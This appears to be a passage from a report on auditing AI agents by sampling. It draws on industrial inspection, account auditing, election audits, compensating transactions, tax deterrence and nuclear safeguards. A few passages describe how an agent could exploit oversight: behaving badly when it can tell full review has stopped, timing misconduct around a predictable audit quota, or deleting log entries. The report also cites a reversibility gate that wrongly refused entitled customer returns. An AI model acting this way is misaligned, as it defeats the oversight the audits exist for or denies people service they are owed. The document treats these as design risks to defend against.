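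Hryniewicz considers the return to full inspection after a single bad item the weakest part of CSP-1, because it changes the workload so often. Dodge and a colleague later revised the plan so that inspectors keep sampling after a bad item unless they find another soon afterwards. This avoids full inspection after an isolated error but protects poorly against a sudden decline in quality, so in a further version inspectors check the next four items after each bad one. Other statisticians added several levels of sampling, in which inspectors check a smaller fraction of items as a process's clean record grows. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, if inspectors spend long periods in full inspection, the government may stop accepting the product until the supplier has removed the cause. A company would have a similar reason to take an agent out of service if it never did well enough to move from prior approval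 to sampling.

### Sampling in proportion to value

Counting defects gives a mistaken $50 refund the same weight as a mistaken $6,000 one. Auditors of company accounts care more about the total amount of money that is wrong. They begin by setting a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error they will accept in an account. *Sampling risk* is the risk that their sample leads them to a different conclusion than examining every item would. Like factory inspectors, they can wrongly accept or wrongly reject what they test.

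In *monetary-unit sampling*, auditors sample dollars instead of transactions. They list the transactions, add up the amounts, start at a random dollar and select every Jth dollar after it. They then examine the whole transaction that contains each selected dollar. A transaction's chance of selection is therefore its amount divided by J, and any transaction of J dollars or more is always selected. If auditors expect no errors and want 95% confidence, they set J at a third of the tolerable misstatement, following the rule of three.

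Suppose the retailer pays 9,990 refunds of $50 and ten refunds of $6,000 to business customers, $559,500 in all. Its auditors can tolerate an error of $15,000, so J is $5,000. They examine all ten large refunds and about 100 of the small ones. If they find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the retailer has overpaid by less than $15,000 in total, provided no refund is wrong by more than its own amount.

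A simple random sample of 110 refunds takes the same number of readings but has only a 1.1% chance of including any particular large refund. About nine times in ten, it would include none of the ten large refunds. If the sample contains no bad refunds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 270 bad refunds out of the 10,000. Those 270 could include all ten large ones, so the retailer might still have lost about $73,000.

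| | Monetary-unit sampling | Simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds examined | about 110 | 110 |
| Chance of examining a given $6,000 refund | 100% | 1.1% |
| Possible loss after a clean sample | $15,000 | about $73,000 |

Sampling by value depends on the recorded amounts. A refund that the agent wrongly refused has no amount in the payment log, so auditors need a separate sample of refusals to find it. A deleted account may appear in the log at $0, in which case it can't be selected either. To include such actions, a company would have to assign each type of action a figure for the harm it could do, such as M, the maximum harm. If a deletion can't be undone, even an audit that examined every deletion would come too late.

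### Auditing an election before certifying it

Election officials can sometimes avoid that problem by auditing after the count but before the result becomes final. In a *risk-limiting audit*, which the statistician Philip Stark developed, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. They stop if the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count every ballot by hand and correct the result if it was wrong. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that a wrong result would escape correction. Colorado began using these audits statewide in 2017.

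A narrower margin requires a larger sample. Suppose machines count 100,000 ballots and report that one candidate won by 51% to 49%, a margin of 2,000 votes. Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so the reported winner can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1%. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen ballots all match the machines' records, officials can confirm the result with a risk limit of 5%. With a margin of 200 votes, they would need about 3,000 matching ballots. If some ballots don't match, officials need a stricter rule than drawing another 300 and repeating the test, because each extra chance to stop would raise the risk of confirming a wrong result.

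If the machines keep only totals and no record of each ballot, officials need to examine many more ballots, because they can check only whether the sample favours the reported winner. With a two-point margin, they would typically need about 15,000 ballots to reach the same risk limit. An AI agent's record of what it did in each case and why helps auditors in the same way as a record of each ballot, because they can compare each entry with the evidence for that case.

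A risk-limiting audit tests whether errors were large enough to change a decision, which takes much less evidence than finding every error. The retailer could hold today's refunds while auditors check a sample to decide whether the batch is accurate enough to pay, and expand the sample if the first results are poor. The retailer must still be able to cancel the payments during the audit, and it needs time to read the whole batch if the sample fails.

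### What breaks the calculations

Most of these methods assume that errors are independent and that the error rate is constant, but AI agents may violate both assumptions. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, uses these two conditions to define a process in *statistical control*.

The rule of three bounds the rate of bad actions among everything the agent did, even when errors are correlated, as long as auditors choose individual actions at random. It fails if auditors sample actions in clusters. Suppose they read 30 customer sessions of ten actions each, and a fault affects either all ten actions in a session or none. The 300 actions then provide only 30 independent observations, so a clean result limits the bad-action rate to about 10% instead of 1%.

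Even a properly random sample covers only the situations that arose while the auditors were sampling. For example, an agent that refunds the delivery charge twice on split orders will rarely make that error in a month when almost every order fits in one parcel. If a sale then brings thousands of orders too large for one parcel, the agent's error rate will rise even though nobody has changed the agent.

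When the company changes the model, the old evidence may no longer apply. If the retailer installs a new model after 250 of its 300 clean observations, it has only 50 observations of the new model, enough to put an upper bound of 6% on its error rate. Combining the two periods would give a bound of 1%, but that bound would apply to a mix of the two models, and the retailer now uses only the new one.

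CSP-1 still gives some protection when quality is unstable, but much less. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan guarantees a limit on the average share of bad items even without statistical control. For i = 100 and q = 5%, the limit rises from Dodge's 1.5% to 15.8%. In the worst case, every item is good during full inspection and every item is bad during sampling. Inspectors then pass 100 good items and miss an average of 19 bad ones before catching one, so 19 of every 120 items, or 15.8%, are bad and missed. Hryniewicz notes that critics find this case hardly realistic, because it requires an "evil demon" who knows which stage the inspector has reached. An agent that could tell when reviewers were checking everything might come close to this worst case.

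Auditors can respond to clustering by choosing actions individually, and to a new model by starting a new sample, but a larger sample doesn't help them find errors they can't recognise. If an impostor asks the agent to close someone else's account and gives the right password, the request, the plan and the log all look correct. The detection rate for that kind of error is zero, so 3/(n × s2) sets no limit, whatever n is. Even a 90% average detection rate for other errors doesn't change this. Auditors need evidence from outside the log, such as a complaint from the account's owner. Similarly, if someone has replaced the paper ballots in an election, a full hand count will confirm the wrong winner.

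## Theory: reversibility, detection lag and maximum harm

When a customer complains that an impostor closed their account, the retailer has to find out whether it can restore the account. The cost model represents this as a single number, the recoverable share r. In practice, r depends on the kind of action, what other people have done since, and how long the error went unnoticed.

### Degrees of reversibility

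| Degree | Example from the retailer | What remains after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reversal | Restoring an edited delivery note from a saved copy | Nothing, if nobody used the wrong note |
| Compensation | Billing a customer for a duplicate refund | Collection costs, and the refunds that customers never repay |
| Undo window | Restoring an account that the software hides for 30 days before erasing it | Little within 30 days, the whole harm afterwards |
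| No reversal | Sending a customer's address to a stranger | The whole harm |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever makes the correction must be able to restore that state alone, and the correction must come before any outsider sees the changed state or acts on it. An audit log can meet the first condition even when the other two are unmet.

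Undoing a command may leave its consequence in place. If a retailer's agent emails a password to the wrong person, the retailer can delete the stored message, but the recipient may have already read it. Changing the password protects the account from then on, but doesn't undo any copying the recipient has already done. Waghmare and Sufi classify the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the software can delete the message.

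Undoing an action late can also do new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but could not resolve cases where both edits fell on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added later, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't measure how often such losses happen.

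### Compensating transactions

Database researchers studied this problem in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A long transaction can hold up shorter ones for hours because they need the same data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes. If a later step fails, the system runs a *compensating transaction* for each completed step, such as cancelling a seat reservation.

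By then, other transactions may have relied on the completed steps. The system could undo those transactions too, and everything that relied on them, but the number of reversals can grow uncontrollably. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) described compensation as the alternative. Compensation leaves the dependent transactions in place and brings the database to a consistent state, which may differ from the state it would have reached without the mistake.

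Their everyday example is a customer who returns goods. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it gives cash or credit, cancels the supplier's order, or removes the name from the list. Software can sometimes derive the compensation from the log, but in other cases a programmer has to define it beforehand.

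Compensation can fail too. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, mentions a charge that times out and then goes through after the system has refunded it. It also warns against putting a payout or an email too early in a saga, because nobody can retract it if a later step fails. An agent closing an account can likewise export the records and cancel the subscriptions first and leave erasing the data until last, and a reviewer can check that one step with the results of the others in view.

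### How many errors run before an audit stops them

Suppose a fault produces bad actions of one error class, and an audit finding lets engineers stop the whole class. The audit catches any given bad action with probability q × s2. Let m be the average number of bad actions up to and including the first one caught. The first bad action always runs. With probability 1 − q × s2 the auditors miss it and the count starts again, so

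m = 1 + (1 − q × s2)m, which gives m = 1/(q × s2)

More bad actions run during the detection lag L. If the fault produces k bad actions a day, the average total is

N = 1/(q × s2) + kL

With a 5% audit, a detection rate of 90%, ten bad actions a day and a lag of two days, N is 22 + 20, or about 42 on average. About one time in 20, more than 65 bad actions run before the audit catches one, and another 20 run during the lag.

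The same 42 errors can be trivial or disastrous. The retailer makes only a few deletions a day, so the right-hand column uses a hypothetical larger company whose agent wrongly deletes business accounts worth $50,000 each.

| | Refunds | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions before the fault is fixed | 42 | 42 |
| Harm from each | $50 | $50,000 |
| Total harm | $2,100 | $2.1 million |
| Recoverable share | 95% | 0% |
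| Final loss | about $105 | about $2.1 million |

The refund figure assumes that staff search the log for all 42 and try to recover each one.

Prior approval can stop a class of errors much sooner than auditing. If reviewers recognise 90% of the bad plans in a class, and block all later ones once they have recognised one, an average of 0.11 bad plans run first and the deletions cost about $5,600. If they recognise only 13.6%, an average of 6.4 run and the deletions cost about $318,000. Reviewers who cannot recognise the class at all never stop it, whereas auditors may eventually see a complaint about it.

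The detection lag limits how much a bigger audit can help. Doubling the audit to 10% lowers the total from 42 bad actions to 31, and reading every completed action still leaves 21, because 20 run during the two-day lag. Cutting the lag to an hour while still reading 5% leaves about 23. Reading every action and cutting the lag to an hour leaves between one and two.

For rare errors, the lag hardly matters, but the sampling fraction matters a great deal. A fault that causes one bad deletion a month will run for almost two years before a 5% audit catches it. Suppose the company now hides deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them. If the fault causes ten bad deletions a day, the audit typically leads to a response within about four days of the first one, so staff can usually restore every account. If it causes one a month, staff can restore only the latest account, and the other 21 or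 so deletions cost more than $1 million. An undo window therefore protects well against frequent errors but poorly against rare ones, unless the account owners notice and complain in time.

### The value of waiting

An irreversible action also removes the chance to use anything the company learns later. Arrow and Fisher analysed this loss for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A decision-maker who preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but cannot restore it after building. If they may learn more about the land's value in the meantime, preserving it now has extra value, even if they are indifferent to risk. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published in the same year.

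For example, an agent might propose to delete an account that looks abandoned. A correct deletion saves $1,000 in storage and legal costs. There is a 1% chance that the owner still uses the account, in which case deletion costs $50,000. The company can delete the account today, or write to the owner and decide in a week. The delay costs $20.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
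| Delete today | 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $50,000 | $490 |
| Wait, learn nothing, delete | $490 − $20 | $470 |
| Wait, and keep the account if the owner replies | 0.99 × $1,000 − $20 | $970 |

If we compare expected costs without accounting for learning, deleting today is better than waiting, because it is worth $490 and waiting is worth $470. If every owner who still uses an account replies, waiting is worth $970. The $500 difference between the last two rows is the quasi-option value. If only half of those owners reply, waiting is worth $720, which is still more than deleting today.

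The earlier cost formula treated delay only as a cost, d. Here a delay costing $20 brings in information worth $500. But waiting for approval gains nothing if no new information arrives and the reviewer knows no more than the agent did. The company could also hide the account today and erase it in a week, which delays only the irreversible part and needs a reviewer only if the owner replies.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. An owner's reply fits that assumption, but evidence about how well a new model handles deletions fits it less well, because a company that blocks every deletion will never see how they turn out. The company would do better to let the model delete some accounts that the company has fully backed up.

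### Losses too large to average

Average costs are a good guide when a company can absorb each loss, but not when one action could bankrupt it. Suppose a company has $10 million in capital, and once in 10 million actions its agent makes a wrong payment that loses $50 million. The average loss is $5 an action. In the earlier example, prior approval cost $6.95 more per plan than a 5% audit, so on average even flawless approval would cost more than the harm it prevented.

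At 1,000 actions a day, however, the company has a 31% chance of suffering such a loss within ten years. Auditing would save it about $25 million on reviews over that time. Even if it kept all of that money, it would have only $35 million to cover a $50 million loss, and clients or creditors would bear the rest. The company therefore needs to consider M, the maximum harm, separately from H, the average.

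Auditors can't settle the matter by sampling. By the rule of three, they would need 30 million clean actions to rule out a rate above one in 10 million, and at this company's pace the agent would take 82 years to produce them. Even then, they would have shown only that the risk was no greater than the 31% a decade that was the original concern.

Even if someone must approve every plan that could do ruinous harm, some risk remains, because approvers miss things too. If they recognise 90% of bad payments, the ten-year risk falls from 31% to about 4%, which many owners would still find too high. If they recognise 13.6%, it falls only to 27%. A company that relies on approval alone depends for its survival on a detection rate it has probably never measured for this kind of payment.

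Limiting what an action can do caps the harm from an error whether or not anyone notices it. If the bank rejects any payment above $10,000 from the agent, no single payment can lose more than that. A fault could still make the agent send many payments, and 42 payments of $10,000 come to $420,000, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. Disclosures are harder to cap than money, but the company can limit how many customer records the agent may open.

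Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting several such limits, from a sandbox (an isolated environment in which the agent runs) to restrictions on network access, request rates and spending. They recommend this even where people approve actions, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Tighter limits also stop the agent from doing useful work. For a company facing ruin, that loss seems acceptable, with prior approval kept for the few payments that must exceed the limit.

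### Rules that tie the check to reversibility

In several recent proposals, the required check depends on whether the action can be undone and how much harm it could do. In Ghanem's framework, an action outside the envelope of reversible actions described earlier must wait for a person. If it cannot wait, the machine may not take it. Full autonomy, with no sampled audit, is allowed only when undo is fast and automatic, the possible harm is low, an independent check exists, and outsiders have little influence over the machine's inputs.

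Huang and Zhou would sort actions by reversibility and impact, blocking forbidden ones, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. They sketch designs for lending, legal work, network operations and hospital triage, but ran no experiment on whether the rule reduces harm. Ghanem's rule is also untested.

Waghmare and Sufi built software that sorts actions into five classes. Under their suggested policy, if an action changes nothing, the agent acts freely. If the action can be exactly reversed, the agent acts and then notifies someone. If it can be compensated for at a known cost, the agent asks first or stays within an approved budget. If recovery would be hard, the agent asks every time, and if recovery is impossible, it never acts on its own.

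Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of the software to records of 2,158 past runs by one AI model. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have asked 1,895 times, so the software would have saved reviewers no work compared with the rule. In 29 other runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action. The software would have paused all 29 actions, and the simple rule would have paused 18. The 11 extra pauses all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Because the runs were recordings, the test could not show what a reviewer would have decided or how the agent would have responded.

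In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on live agents in simulated customer service. Before each action that changes data, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. It blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. Six AI models worked on tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, and task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that had done best without the gate got worse. On retail tasks, five of the six got worse.

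The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. When Kang and colleagues removed most of the undo rules for one model, so that the gate refused nearly every change, the model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with all the rules in place. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless. The case for matching the check to reversibility therefore still rests on arguments like those above, with little direct evidence from agents.

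### Who decides what is reversible

These rules depend on a correct label for each action, and designers disagree about where it should come from. A tool's makers know it best, and under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, they can mark it as read-only or destructive. However, the standard includes a warning not to trust these hints unless they come from a trusted source. In the system described in *L3M* (2026), the software that runs the agent sets the rating instead of the tool. It looks at the kinds of effect the tool can have and bases the rating on the one that is hardest to undo. Kang and colleagues have a person write the rules for each business, and they acknowledge that a missing rule could let an irreversible action through. Ghanem leaves the thresholds to the person accountable for the outcome.

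The ratings depend on their source. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own ratings of 481 tools with ratings derived from the makers' hints. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference decided whether the agent would need approval. Their own ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a selection with help from an AI system, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from what a reviewer counts as part of the action, such as an automatic notification that someone may read.

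Even a careful reversibility label may be wrong in some circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but was lost in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. These results make it hard to accept the view in *Revisable by Design* (2026) that a task's reversibility is a property of its tools, known before the agent starts.

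Whether a product return counts as a reversal or as an irreversible action depends on the point of view. For Korth and colleagues, a return is the standard example of undoing a purchase. In Kang and colleagues' rules, accepting a return is itself an irreversible action with effects outside the system, so the gate repeatedly refused returns that customers may have been entitled to, 150 times for one model. A company can find out whether some of its own agent's actions can be undone by rehearsing the recovery. For example, it could delete a test account, let other staff work in the system for two days, and then try to restore the account.

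## Theory: random inspection as deterrence, in tax offices and nuclear safeguards

Someone who expects to be audited may behave better, so audits can prevent an account from being deleted even though they can't restore it afterwards. Tax offices and nuclear inspectors rely on this effect because they can examine only part of what they are responsible for.

### When breaking a rule pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. Let G be what someone gains by breaking a rule, a the chance that the authorities catch them, and F the total they then have to pay. If they care only about their average income, they break the rule when

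G > a × F

Allingham and Sandmo applied this idea to tax evasion in 1972. In their model, declaring income is like making a safe investment, because taxpayers know how much tax they will pay on it. Hiding income is like making a risky one, because they will pay either nothing or a penalty rate.

Suppose a shopkeeper can save $3,000 in tax by hiding some of her income. If the tax office finds out, she owes the $3,000 plus a $3,000 fine. Hiding the income saves her money on average unless the office has at least a 50% chance of catching her. That chance is the sampling fraction times the detection rate, q × s2, so if auditors recognise 90% of hidden income, the office must audit about 56% of shopkeepers to reach 50%.

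| What she pays if the office catches her | Chance of detection needed | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 5% | 5.6% |
| $12,000 | 25% | 27.8% |
| $6,000 | 50% | 55.6% |
| $3,000 (the tax alone) | 100% | impossible |

A cap on penalties therefore raises the audit rate needed for deterrence. In the last row, even auditing everyone would not deter her, because she has a 10% chance of keeping the money and loses nothing if she is caught.

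Becker points out that detection takes the time of police, judges and juries, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them heavily. But many offenders could not pay such fines, and Becker mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict.

How well a penalty deters people also depends on their attitude to risk. A 5% chance of losing $60,000 and a 50% chance of losing $6,000 both cost $3,000 on average, but people who dislike risk will fear the first more, and people who like risk will fear the second more. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in American states, which usually found that the chance of conviction had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. He infers that these offenders like risk. Frequent audits with smaller fines would deter such people more than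 rare audits with enormous ones.

### The inspection game

The tax office also chooses whether to audit, and it would prefer not to audit honest people. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes an *inspection game* as a model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules they may have a reason to break. Suppose an audit costs the office $500, and pursuing a case of evasion costs another $500. The office recovers the missing tax if it audits, and doesn't count fines as a gain. To keep the arithmetic simple, auditors now recognise all hidden income.

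| | Shopkeeper declares everything | Shopkeeper hides income |
|---|---|---|
| Office audits | Office −$500, shopkeeper $0 | Office −$1,000, shopkeeper −$3,000 |
| Office doesn't audit | Office $0, shopkeeper $0 | Office −$3,000, shopkeeper +$3,000 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the office always audited, the shopkeeper would declare everything, and the office would then do better to stop. Once it stopped, she would hide income, and the office would want to audit again. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides choose at random with probabilities that give neither a reason to change.

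Let x be the chance of an audit and y the chance that the shopkeeper hides income. She is willing to choose at random only if hiding and declaring are worth the same to her:

−3,000x + 3,000(1 − x) = 0, so x = 50%

The office is willing to choose at random only if auditing and not auditing cost it the same:

−500(1 − y) − 1,000y = −3,000y, so y = 20%

The shopkeeper's payoffs determine the audit rate, and the office's payoffs determine the evasion rate. If the law raises her total payment from $6,000 to $12,000, the audit rate falls to 25%, but the evasion rate stays at 20%. The office responds to the higher penalty by auditing less, until hiding income is as attractive as before. If the cost of an audit falls to $250, the audit rate stays at 50% and evasion halves to 10%, because auditing is now worthwhile even when few people evade.

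### Announcing a random schedule

The office can do better by announcing its audit rate and keeping to it. Michael Maschler showed this in 1966 for arms-control inspections, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the result to repeated violations with different rewards. If the office commits to auditing 51% of shopkeepers, a shopkeeper who hides income loses money on average, so shopkeepers declare everything. The office then spends $255 per shopkeeper on audits, compared with the $600 it loses to audits and unpaid tax in the mixed equilibrium.

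The higher penalty also becomes useful when the office can commit to an audit rate. If the shopkeeper would have to pay $12,000, the office can announce a rate just above 25% and spend about $125 per shopkeeper.

The announcement deters the shopkeeper only if he believes it. Once everyone complies, each audit costs $500 and finds nothing, so the office is tempted to skip it. Von Stengel suggests using a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose probability outsiders can verify. A company that audits an AI agent will face the same temptation to skip audits after months of clean results.

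A random schedule can fail if the inspected party can see when the inspections are over. Melvin Dresher studied this problem for arms control in 1962, with an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods. Suppose there are three periods and one visit, and that a violator loses as much by being caught as it gains from an undetected violation. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 25%, the second with 25% and the third with 50%. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules until the visit and then breaks them if any periods remain. The visit comes before the last period half the time, so half the time the inspected party can break the rules without being caught.

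Making a new random draw in each period avoids this, because a visit today then doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. Von Stengel mentions, as a possible extension, a treaty that would fix the frequency of inspections with a public random device. A company's auditors can do the equivalent by deciding independently whether to check each action. If they stop for the month after reading their quota, anyone who can see their progress knows when it is safe to misbehave.

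*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspections. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that inspectors tell the other side their procedures, and concludes that under reasonable assumptions the other side will then comply, even if the inspectors sometimes raise false alarms.

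However, according to *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012), instead of committing in advance, an enforcer may do better to wait, see how much people are breaking the rules, and adjust. Which approach is better depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. The paper also disputes earlier writers' view that offenders can't move first because they can't credibly commit to an illegal act. It gives examples in which the offence is visible and hard to reverse.

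### Nuclear safeguards and the time to make a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. Inspectors can find a diversion only after it has happened, so the agency has had to decide how soon they must find it.

The IAEA's inspection goals start from a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The *timeliness goal* is the target time for detecting a diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares conversion times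 with the timeliness goals.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of these, such as fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals apply in states where the agency hasn't concluded that all nuclear material and activities are declared. Elsewhere, it may allow more time.

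For metal, the goal is about three times as long as the conversion time. Inspectors who came once a month could meet the goal and still arrive after a state had finished the bomb parts. Cochran finds the conversion estimate realistic because he calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high.

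Making the visits random wouldn't solve the problem at that frequency. If inspectors have a 1 in 30 chance of coming on any given day, they have only a 29% chance of coming within ten days of a diversion. For a 90% chance, they would have to come about every five days on average. Even then, the agency's staff would have to report to its board, the board would have to report to the United Nations Security Council, and governments would have to act. Cochran thinks the conversion times for metal and fresh fuel are too short for these steps. In practice, he adds, limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

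Detecting a diversion afterwards is therefore enough only if the whole detection lag L, including the response, is shorter than the conversion time. Likewise, auditors have to find a mistaken account deletion, and staff have to correct it, before the undo window closes.

Inspectors can sometimes check just before a step that would make later checking difficult. Once operators have sealed used fuel in dry storage casks, inspectors can hardly reach it. The agency therefore requires inspectors to verify the fuel before operators seal it, with samples large enough to give a high chance of detecting a diversion. A company could likewise sample deleted accounts on the last day before permanently erasing them.

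### Surprise visits and lasting evidence

Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, are hard to monitor with scheduled inspections. A plant licensed to make reactor fuel could make highly enriched uranium between visits, and a reconfigured plant can reach full production within hours. In the early 1980s, six countries agreed on an approach that gives inspectors access to the halls where the centrifuges stand, with an element of surprise. The approach also had to protect the operators' trade secrets.

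Since 1995, inspectors have also wiped surfaces in these halls and analysed the particles. An operator can hardly avoid releasing some particles, so a visit can reveal what the plant was doing earlier. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, says this has become a significant deterrent. Because the particles persist, the timing of a visit matters less for detection, but governments don't get more time to respond. The method also misses some violations. Miller noted, for example, that inspectors could not detect a plant making more low-enriched uranium than it declared, and a state could feed the excess into a secret plant.

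A log that an AI agent cannot alter could serve the same purpose as the particles. If the agent can delete entries, an audit of the log can find only what the agent has left in it.

### How many items to inspect

Inspectors use a short formula to decide how many items to check in a store. Let N be the number of items, n the number inspected, d the number that a state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and β the chance of missing all of them. Each falsified item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all d stay out is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

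n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four of them to obtain 8 kg. For a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one of those four, β is 10% and n is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), which rounds up to 88. The formula slightly overstates the sample size needed because it treats the four chances as independent. An exact calculation gives 87. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* likewise found that the exact answer is at most three items lower in all the cases that matter for safeguards.

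| Plutonium in each of 200 containers | Containers needed for 8 kg | Sample for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 180 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 88 |
| 0.2 kg | 40 | 12 |

The more harm a single item can do, the larger the sample has to be. When a state needs many items to do serious harm, a small sample will probably include one of them. If one container is enough for a bomb, inspectors have to check 90% of the containers. The retailer's deletions pose the same problem, because a single bad deletion is already serious.

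The formula assumes that containers hold equal amounts, that the state empties as few as possible, and that inspectors recognise an empty one. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* drops the assumption of equal amounts, which makes both d and the required sample size uncertain. A state could also take a little from each of many containers. Inspectors respond by measuring some containers more precisely. They need fewer of these measurements because more containers would be missing material.

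The IAEA calls the level of deterrence its safeguards achieve "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. According to *Inspector Leadership*, inspected parties choose to comply in the vast majority of cases. That could be because inspection deters them, or because most states never wanted to cheat.

### Why tax offices also audit at random

A tax office usually has more time than a nuclear inspector, because it can still collect unpaid tax years later, with interest. It can therefore focus on the returns that look most suspicious. The US Internal Revenue Service scores returns by computer to help choose which to audit, and also audits a random sample.

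Random audits usually find evasion less often than targeted ones, but they help an office estimate how much evasion its targeting misses. Suppose an office receives 10,000 returns, audits the 500 with the highest risk scores and finds evasion in 200. It also audits 100 randomly chosen returns from the other 9,500 and finds evasion in five. The targeted audits are eight times as likely to find evasion. But if the 5% rate holds for all 9,500 returns, then 475 of them involve evasion, more than twice as many as the targeted audits found. With only 100 random audits, the true number could plausibly be between about 150 and 1,100.

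The targeted audits can't provide this estimate. Applying their 40% rate to everyone would give 4,000 evaders, while counting only those caught would give 200. The targeted audits also can't reveal much about mistakes in the risk score. An office that audits only high-scoring returns never learns which low-scoring ones were false, so it may keep giving a new kind of evasion a low score. The Internal Revenue Service uses its random audits to estimate unpaid tax and to update its scoring.

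If taxpayers learn that the tax office audits only deductions above $10,000, they can falsely claim $9,900 without risking an audit. Random sampling gives every return some chance of selection, although a very small chance deters little unless the penalty is large. The next section describes field experiments that have tested how taxpayers and officials respond to the threat of an audit.

A company can use the same mixture for its agent. The company might read every refund above $1,000 and every refund to a newly opened account, plus a random sample of the rest. It can use the random sample to check whether those two rules cover the agent's real mistakes.

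### Whether an audit can deter an AI agent

The theories above concern people, companies and states. When an AI agent chooses the action, an audit could influence the company that uses the agent, the developer that trained it, or the agent itself.

A company should respond to the prospect of an audit much as it responds to liability. If it expects to pay for mistakes, it has a reason to prevent them, and so does a developer that could lose customers. Both decide how careful to be before the agent acts, so the prospect of an audit can prevent even irreversible harm. But this works only if they lose something when the audit finds a mistake. If managers can ignore the findings, F is close to zero and no audit rate will deter them.

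It is much less certain that the agent itself responds to the prospect of an audit. Becker's approach doesn't assume that offenders have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly, but it does require their behaviour to change with its costs and benefits. Avenhaus and Krieger separate inspection games from quality control, where no adversary acts strategically. If the agent refunds the delivery charge twice because it misreads split orders, it is more like a faulty machine than a tax evader. Telling it about an audit will probably not make it read the orders correctly.

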